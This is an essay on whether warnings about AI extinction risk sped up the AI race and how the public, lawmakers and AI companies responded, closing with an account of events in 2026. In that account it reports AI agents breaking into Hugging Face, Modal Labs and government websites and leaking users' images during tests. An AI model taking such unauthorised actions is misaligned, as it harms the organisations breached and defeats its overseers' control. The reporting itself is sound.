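Most of the advances behind modern AI came from people who were not worried about human extinction. Video game sales funded the graphics chips that researchers used to train neural networks. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Three leaders of this work, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, played down the danger in the mid-2010s, so warnings can hardly have drawn them into the field. Google and Facebook were already hiring such researchers for ordinary commercial reasons.

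But those companies were not all trying to build AGI. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, an essay written when those three companies led the field, argued that believers in AGI were driving progress towards it more than profit or rivalry between countries was. It claimed with fair confidence that no other major organisation had a sound plan for reaching AGI, and suggested that the goal might fade if the three closed. Google's behaviour gives this some support. Google invented the transformer and had far more money and computing power than OpenAI, yet OpenAI was first to turn the design into a product that drew worldwide attention.

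Since then Meta, Musk's company xAI and several Chinese developers have joined the race. Their entry shows that plenty of people without much fear of AI will build it once they can see a profit. But most of them committed large sums only after ChatGPT, so it is unclear from this when they would have begun if OpenAI had never existed.

Some evidence could help to separate the two explanations:

- If hardware and deep learning made the race inevitable, people who had the skills and money but had never heard the warnings should have pursued AGI seriously before 2022. Few did so on the scale of the three companies.
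- If warnings created the ambition, founders' letters and notes from before they heard them should show little interest in AGI. Hassabis's history points the other way, while Altman's emails are consistent with a strong influence.
- If the money was hard to replace, DeepMind's early records should show other investors refusing. Mallaby's book suggests they did. Anthropic soon attracted much larger sums from Google and Amazon, so its early backers may have mattered less.

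The histories suggest that people worried about AI helped determine who led the race to build it and probably made the race start sooner, perhaps by a few years, though nobody has measured the effect. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes someone who believes that AI safety ideas and their followers played a "pretty substantial role" in founding all three companies. That person would feel better if none of the companies existed, but is "quite uncertain".

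Whether an earlier start was worth it depends on what the worried founders did with their position. Tallinn told Hsu that Hassabis had planned to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. The plan failed once OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because people and ideas moved between the companies and kept them close together. In the race models, a leader can be careful without losing the race only when it is well ahead. One safety-minded founder might therefore have made the race safer, but there were several who didn't trust one another, and none kept the lead needed to be careful.

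By late 2026, investors no longer need a warning to learn that AI is valuable. The earlier reaction most likely to recur is people concluding that someone will build AI anyway, so it had better be them. A warning invites that conclusion if it leaves listeners thinking a slowdown is impossible, as Altman's May 2015 email illustrates.

### The open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Tallinn, Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

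Tallinn told Hsu that the institute debated the six-month limit internally and included it partly to make clear that no pause was feasible without governments. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. Anthropic told Semafor that its policy is never to sign petitions. Tallinn complained of a "dissonance" between the companies' private concern and their public avoidance of any step that would address it.

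All three men did sign the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May, in a personal capacity, alongside Hinton and Bengio. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but called for no specific action. The heads of the companies publicly acknowledged the danger two months after declining to pause over it.

No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, and gaps between large training runs are normal. Google released its Gemini models in December, and Anthropic released Claude 3 the following March. Governments did more than they had before, but none imposed a moratorium. In July, seven companies gave the White House voluntary promises about testing and security. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. At a British summit in November,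 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm.

Much of this was already under way, so the letters cannot be credited with all of it. *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety* (Kahn, 2023) was written four days before the May statement appeared. By then Altman had called for an agency to oversee powerful AI, Microsoft had backed the idea, and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published a joint proposal for testing dangerous models. The European Union had proposed its AI law in 2021. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed officials and signatories at the same time, so both the letters and the policies may have been responses to those products.

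The British summit is the strongest candidate for a direct link to the extinction statement. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, responded publicly to the statement within days and announced the summit on 7 June. But he had also met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement, so even in this case it is hard to separate the effect of the public warning from that of private contact.

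The claim that the letters encouraged people to build AI needs the same care. Torres points out that Musk signed the first letter and announced xAI four months later. He may have hoped to delay his rivals, but the letter can't have given him the idea, because he had incorporated xAI on 9 March, before it appeared. Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January. This timing suggests that ChatGPT drew far more money into AI in 2023 than any warning did.

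### Whether talk of extinction works as advertising

Kahn also described a common suspicion, held by some AI experts, that these warnings are a cynical ploy to make current products sound more powerful and to distract regulators from existing harms such as bias and the use of people's data without consent. If they are right, outsiders who repeat the warnings help the companies market their products.

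David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, rejected this at a Canadian parliamentary hearing transcribed by openparliament.ca. He said the concerns go back decades, well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but thought they were mostly frightened by what they were close to building and wanted someone to step in.

The idea is older than the companies, so they didn't invent it, but they may still exploit it. Tallinn described a motive that critics often miss. Talented AI researchers tend to understand that the technology could get out of hand, so they find a leader who admits the risk more credible than one who dismisses it. He thought Mark Zuckerberg's willingness to pay enormous sums for staff was at least some evidence that dismissing the risk makes hiring more expensive. On this account, talking about extinction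 helps a company recruit even if it doesn't sell subscriptions, and a leader can benefit from such talk while sincerely believing it.

A better test of sincerity is whether the speaker accepts rules that would hurt the company. Altman's behaviour in May 2023 was mixed. He called for a new regulator, but in the week of Kahn's article he also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's draft law, a threat he withdrew two days later. Students picketed his talk in London and quoted his own remark that AI could mean "lights out for all of us", so even if that remark was advertising, it also helped his opponents make their case.

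The objection is much weaker against people who have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google that month to speak more freely. People outside the companies can also avoid helping them by asking for a specific restraint the companies don't want.

### Describing AI as a contest between nations

Officials can also see a warning about AI as an opportunity. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race. They argued that the talk alone could make countries feel insecure, encourage them to rush, and make it harder to discuss safety across borders. An actual race would add pressure to cut corners and raise the chance of conflict, and it could leave the winner with too much power. They proposed describing AI instead as a shared effort that would benefit everyone.

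American politicians have mostly done the opposite. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. Hsu, who had recently visited leading AI researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, found them less preoccupied with AGI than Americans are.

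*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a game between two countries. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which is why supporters of racing consider it unavoidable.

That reasoning treats the rival's choice as fixed, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the country races, an outcome worth 2, but has only a 20 percent chance of racing if the country holds back. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. With these payoffs, restraint is better whenever it brings the rival's chance of racing below one third. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show how race rhetoric could fulfil its own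 prediction. When a country announces a race, its rival thinks the country is more likely to race and so has less reason to hold back.

The main reply is that the contest is real and the language only describes it. China said in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its companies compete hard with American ones. A government could also hide a crash programme. These are good reasons to watch China closely, but competing to sell AI is different from rushing to build superintelligence before anyone can control it. To show that rhetoric itself influences the contest, researchers would need cases in which Chinese leaders changed their plans in response to particular American statements, as false reports of a missile gap once changed American plans.

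Some race rhetoric has come from people who take the danger seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in a widely read June 2024 essay that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the essay was reportedly influential among American policymakers. The commission made its Manhattan Project recommendation five months later, although its members already had plenty of reasons to want to beat China.

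Companies also benefit from this language. OpenAI has told the US government that rules on copyrighted training material would harm America's chances against China. A speaker who tells officials how much power the winner of a race would gain supports that argument, even if the rest of the briefing is about safety. Tallinn thinks countries still need a shared understanding of how much trouble the race puts everyone in. He noted that Chinese officials say they are open to coordination, but said he couldn't tell what lay behind their words. Other governments can test that offer by negotiating, but this will be harder once they have told their voters that only one country can win.

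## How the public and lawmakers respond to warnings

People who warn the public about AI usually hope that the public will hear and believe the warning, that enough voters will come to care about AI more than about other political questions, and that lawmakers will respond by passing a rule that makes AI safer. A campaign can stall at any step, and researchers know far more about the early steps than about the last one.

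### Reaching people

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, argued in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. In his view, think tanks behave as if everyone had heard the argument and needed persuading, which makes them worry too much about looking respectable.

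Campaigners can reach large audiences fairly cheaply. Besides the video that drew 1.6 million views, ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects since 2025 and plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. By comparison, donors in the field spent hundreds of millions over the past decade on persuading elite institutions. But sponsors don't control what else an audience hears. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is silly.

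*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used internet searches as a rough measure of public interest. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters of 2023 and the British summit that followed. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches can miss some interest, because someone who has just read about a danger may feel no need to look it up. Still, they give no sign that years of extinction warnings made many people curious about regulation.

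### Whether a warning changes minds

A public talk at Harvard University in March 2026 seemed to change minds quickly. Guests estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if nobody restrained AI companies. Their median estimate rose from 50 percent before the talk to 70 percent afterwards.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the event. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and had collected counterarguments from colleagues. Questions from the audience took another 13 minutes. Of about 180 guests, 129 filled in an anonymous survey before the event and 113 filled one in afterwards. The two surveys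 could be matched for 89 guests.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. Guests chose among seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer twice. Those who knew least about the subject moved most. (The table leaves out one guest who had heard nothing about it before.)

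| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | Guests | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who spend an evening at a talk about human extinction are not typical voters. These guests started at 50 percent, while AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. The talk shows that interested newcomers can become more worried within about an hour, which fits Alfour's view that many people just haven't heard the argument. It can't show how people who would never attend would respond. The study had no comparison group, and guests may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two people running it.

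Experiments that assign people to messages at random avoid most of these problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online in 2024, which tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms such as biased software and misinformation. Most of the 10,800 participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

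The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance, but there was no such drop in the larger follow-up. Even after reading about extinction, people thought immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe. Readers therefore seem able to worry about both. But the complaint that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms is also about newspaper space and lawmakers' time, which a survey of readers can't measure.

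A smaller experiment suggests that a warning has less effect when people also read counterarguments. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a machine-written summary, about 570 people read arguments for AI risk. Their estimates of the risk rose by an average of 1.3 percent without counterarguments, but when counterarguments were included, more people lowered their estimates than raised them.

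Warnings appear much more persuasive when researchers ask people whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot by the advocate Noah C. Wilson, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading about them for an average of three minutes. Respondents can easily guess which answer the researcher wants.

Little of this effect may last. The Harvard survey took place on the evening of the talk, so it did not measure whether the shift persisted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested persuasion on other subjects. Human persuaders shifted people's answers by 7.3 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but by only 0.4 points at a follow-up, too little to distinguish from zero. AI persuaders' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the Harvard shift faded as fast as the human persuaders' effect, 6 points would become about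 a third of a point. The shift might last better in guests who bought the book or joined a group, so a campaign that reaches the same people repeatedly has a better chance of a lasting effect than a single viral video.

### The choice of danger and messenger

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject to begin with. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists concerned about AI safety, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and respond better to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

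One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, people can take an enormous danger seriously once they have seen a smaller example of it, and a real AI incident would be more persuasive than a forecast.

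*AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the message-testing company Engagious, describes a first round in which the script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the summer of 2026, after the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models became known, Engagious rewrote the script for the second round. People in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants one of those policies may not need to convince anyone about extinction.

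Telling people that a danger is close seems to do little by itself to alarm them. In March 2024, researchers at the University of California, Merced, randomly assigned people to read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read the earliest date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read the latest (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*). But by 2026, 27 percent of American workers feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). Seeing what AI can do at work may have persuaded people more than a date in a short text did.

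### Agreement with a pollster and concern that moves votes

By the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers opinion in September, and Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by AP-NORC. In an earlier survey, between 29 May and 3 June, the magazine The Argument also asked 3,008 registered voters how much AI mattered to them. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) discusses the results.

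| Question | Share of respondents | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% in favour | Quinnipiac, September |
| Are you concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73%, including 38% very concerned | Quinnipiac, September |
| Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes | AP-NORC, October |
| Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | 27% yes | The Argument, May–June |
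| Is AI one of your two top issues? | 6% yes | The Argument, May–June |

The last two answers are hard to reconcile. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. Since 27 percent thought it likely in total, only about 7 percent of that group can have ranked AI that highly, hardly more than among voters in general. Perhaps many of them don't really believe extinction is likely, since saying so in a survey has no consequences for them. Or they may believe it but see nothing they could do about it.

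Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical until people notice effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Jain cited the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022. The Argument's survey also came before the summer's attacks by AI agents and the insiders' warnings in September, so AI may rank higher now.

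AI was also a low priority in other surveys from before the autumn. More than 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats told the polling company Ipsos that the government should regulate AI and that development should slow down. But Ipsos pollster Alec Tyson said in a report carried by TechYes (2026) that AI did not come near the top when the company asked people what was on their minds. Tyson thought a new issue would need to be acute to compete with the economy and immigration.

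The wording of poll questions also affects the answers. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked voters whether to ban a local data centre that no AI-specific rules covered, and 57 percent said yes. When the alternative was the same data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for a ban fell to 38 percent. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute concluded that voters prefer mandatory standards to both no regulation (78 to 8 percent) and an outright ban (66 to 21 percent). Similarly, in a September Quinnipiac poll, 47 percent wanted to slow development and 30 percent wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The worldwide shutdown MIRI calls for goes further than most voters currently want.

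Campaigners sometimes pick the trend that suits their argument. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay urging them to lead with other harms, says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years in a Seismic survey. Seismic's paper describes that concern as steady at around 60 percent. YouGov has asked Americans the same question repeatedly, and found more of them worried about AI ending the human race in a later poll than in March 2025. Warnings about extinction have evidently not stopped people from becoming more worried.

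Data centres are the clearest case of AI concern turning into action. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area and 48 percent strongly oppose it. According to the same essay on extinction messages, more than 800 community groups in 49 states are organising against such projects, and their number more than doubled in the first three months of 2026. The groups mostly object to water use, higher electricity bills and profits that go elsewhere. Their success would not necessarily make AI safer, because a company that loses one site can build on another.

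### Party lines

Many people who prefer to keep concerns within the research community fear that publicity will make AI safety one political party's cause and lead the other to oppose it. Liberals and conservatives have already diverged in their fear of extinction. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

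Voters divide much less on regulation. The AI Policy Institute calls the differences between the parties negligible, and neither party has become closely identified with the issue. In an NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) republished, 20 percent of voters thought Republicans handled AI better, 19 percent thought Democrats did, and 33 percent thought neither party handled it well.

It is unclear whether warnings caused the split over extinction, because President Trump's administration has made advancing AI a priority and people often adopt the views of leaders they support. But the Engagious test suggests that a warning from the head of an AI company now reaches one side better than the other. Someone who wants to avoid widening the gap could choose a speaker conservatives trust or describe an incident people can check for themselves.

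### What lawmakers do with public concern

The best evidence about officials comes from local government. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved during a year of intense public debate.

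That weakens the claim that publicity always divides people. But ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all appeared between the two surveys, so nobody can separate their effects. General support for regulation is also a poor guide to what an official would vote for. Across the two surveys, 52 percent of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to face any within the next few years. A worried public could push such officials to act before they know which rules would help.

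ControlAI has measured at least one result besides views. A team of three persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures, using arguments that included the risk of extinction. So a message that does badly with the general public can still work on a small audience whose job includes considering national risks. The method was more like ordinary lobbying than a mass campaign. The signatures have no legal force, but a minister can use them to gauge roughly how much support a bill might have.

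### The dispute over a mass movement

Some people who worry about AI want to build a public movement like those for the climate or civil rights. Others think officials should handle the problem with as little publicity as possible. They point out that governments deal with biological weapons and the risk of asteroid impacts without popular demand. Persuading a few hundred lawmakers is also quicker than persuading millions of voters, and a small group can more easily discuss a complicated risk without slogans.

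But no industry profits from asteroid impacts, whereas AI companies and their investors pay for political campaigns against regulation. An official who acts on AI therefore makes powerful enemies and may need voters' support to withstand them. Some of what insiders achieved quietly has proved fragile. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* partly credits insiders for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and for parts of the European Union's AI law. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. But an executive order is easy to cancel even when it is popular, so the loss of this one is only weak evidence about the value of public support.

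Supporters of a movement also argue that public pressure can help people who work in or with AI companies. An outside evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has to be careful about criticising it. If the public distrusted the company enough, the company would need the evaluator's approval more than the evaluator needed access. Distrust is already common. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

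In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht makes the most detailed case against a movement. He thinks a movement needs a stable demand and visible results, and that AI safety offers neither. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on computing power, would now be campaigning for an outdated rule. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count road deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht expects members to drift towards more familiar grievances about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy them with rules that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

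The protests against data centres show that this worry is realistic, although the groups involved did not start as AI safety organisations. Campaigners for a global pause have a partial answer, because "stop until it is safe" is a simple demand that new technology doesn't make obsolete. But that demand only helps if a pause is the right policy, and a movement committed to a pause would find it hard to accept a good compromise.

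Leicht also warns against imitation grassroots campaigns. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill. He attributes the vote largely to popular opposition, which the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn voiced on the right. In his account, senators listened because they believed the opposition was genuine. If safety organisations had spent the previous months recruiting conservative activists, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the opposition as paid for by donors.

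Both sides can cite the vote. Public feeling defeated a measure that expert advice alone might not have stopped, but AI safety groups did not have to create that feeling. The senators also only blocked a proposal, which is usually much easier than passing a complicated new law. Opponents are already attacking safety groups, even without a mass movement. The Inquirer reported that David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. Avoiding publicity would therefore spare these groups less criticism than Leicht hopes.

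His alternative is narrower organisations, each speaking for people with a specific stake in AI. His example is Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. This fits Seismic's finding that messages about children work well. The approach also carries a version of the risk he describes, because Congress could pass an excellent law on such images without restricting the development of superintelligence.

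### Evidence from other movements

British campaigners against slavery both lobbied Parliament and built popular support. Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI in Britain, told Transformer that they changed public opinion very quickly and won against an industry deeply embedded in the economy. But Parliament didn't outlaw the slave trade until 20 years after the campaigners founded their committee in 1787, and abolishing slavery itself took about three more decades. If dangerous AI has an even chance of arriving in each five-year period, a 20-year campaign has only about a 6 percent chance of finishing before it arrives. People who expect it that soon can hope for a faster campaign, but the British example doesn't show that one is possible.

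Climate campaigners united groups with very different concerns behind a single goal, to slow and reverse warming. They connected distant dangers to immediate ones, such as traffic pollution. Climate change also became bitterly partisan in the United States, which PauseAI's American branch says it wants to avoid at all costs. Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear extinction have no comparable shared goal for AI. Leicht draws a similar lesson from the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It brought together people with many different motives behind one demand and won, but nobody managed to redirect that coalition to another cause.

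Extreme groups can also change how the public sees the moderates in their movement, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Radicals can draw attention to a subject and make moderates look reasonable, or they can discredit everyone involved. Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, was unpopular and said its own protests had failed. Yet Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credits it with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate groups won real changes in policy. That is one case, and the government might have acted anyway. The moderates also had a practical request ready that few people would object to.

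Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees them as clearly separate. He doubts this would happen with AI, because few people know the organisations and some share donors. In 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat allegedly made by someone linked to the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Later, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a blog under the suspect's name had discussed the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, but it can't control what other people do after hearing the same warning.

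## The warnings of summer and autumn 2026 and what followed

Between June and November 2026, the heads of AI companies, more than a thousand of their employees and a researcher who resigned all warned the public that AI was advancing too fast to control safely. These months are the fullest recent test of what insiders can achieve by speaking out, but the effect of their warnings is hard to isolate. In the same period, AI agents broke into real organisations, new models made large advances, and Americans elected a new Congress, any of which could have changed policy by itself.

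### June to August

On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism that could pause AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the company as the first frontier developer to do so explicitly. Anthropic disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Amodei, its chief executive, was already impatient with politicians. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared their slowness to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

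On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Anthropic also disclosed three incidents that month in which Claude models had entered real systems during tests.

The petition "Pacing the Frontier" also appeared in July. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it when Axios reported on it, and the number later passed 1,300. They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, and wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept companies from slowing down alone. Some signatories individually gave stronger warnings. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

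Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. At OpenAI, at least, the petition was therefore not a revolt against management. The company's involvement must have made it much safer to sign, and may be one reason the request was so moderate.

By mid-August OpenAI had acted on some of this. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Two days later, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that it was also slowing the release of new models. The slowdown was partial, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model, on 3 September.

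### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at top speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI announced the same day that it had built an "automated research intern". On 8 September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics.

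Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic that day after four months there and gave up his equity. He wrote in a post on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone this decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, both still at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Their support probably mattered a great deal, because readers can easily dismiss one departing employee as disgruntled, and Hubinger ran the company's alignment science.

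Coxon told Wired that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had helped prompt him to speak out, though he thought the problem was broader. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall contrasts Coxon's reading of the break-ins with the calmer view of Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits. Dinaburg regarded them as security incidents and thought better security practices might be a more attainable place to start than alignment. Anthropic had described its three July cases more as operational failures than as alignment failures, but when it disclosed a fourth on 9 September, it put more of the blame on the models' reckless reasoning.

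### What the developers promised

Bloomberg reported on 11 September that Altman had told a staff meeting that a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival companies, was a possibility. Siddiqui (2026) summarised the report in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* and noted that agreement might be hard to reach.

The next day, Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training.

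Altman answered within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him agreeing that the frontier needed pacing and promising evaluators the same access. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but, as Lau and colleagues note, made no such promise.

OpenAI went further on 25 September by pausing training of its most capable models. Three days later, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. This second pause followed another run of incidents. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, says that one leaked users' images and others involved unauthorised access to government websites.

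Four paying users of the companies' chatbots soon responded to the promises with a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. Amodei had written that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Whatever its merits, the suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer promises the company can make alone, which are the hardest to keep under competitive pressure.

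Other critics doubted the motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that everyone slow down. Karpf argued that even if Amodei's concern was genuine, the industry should not police itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. Readers can test it by looking at what each company later gave up.

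### What became of the promises by December

| Promise | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will give evaluators employee-like access | Evaluators have started work |
| OpenAI will do the same | Altman's promise stands, with fewer public details |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | OpenAI speaks of the pause as a past event |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra is available to the public |
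| Anthropic will slow its progress | It released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, then announced a delay to its next model |
| Companies will agree on common limits | They are still discussing what to measure |

The promise of access has held up best. In September Anthropic said it would embed evaluators from several organisations, and it began to publish figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. By 30 November embedded evaluators were at work, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Access does not guarantee disclosure, however, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment showed. At OpenAI, outsiders tested the monitoring system for three weeks, which is much less than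 a permanent presence.

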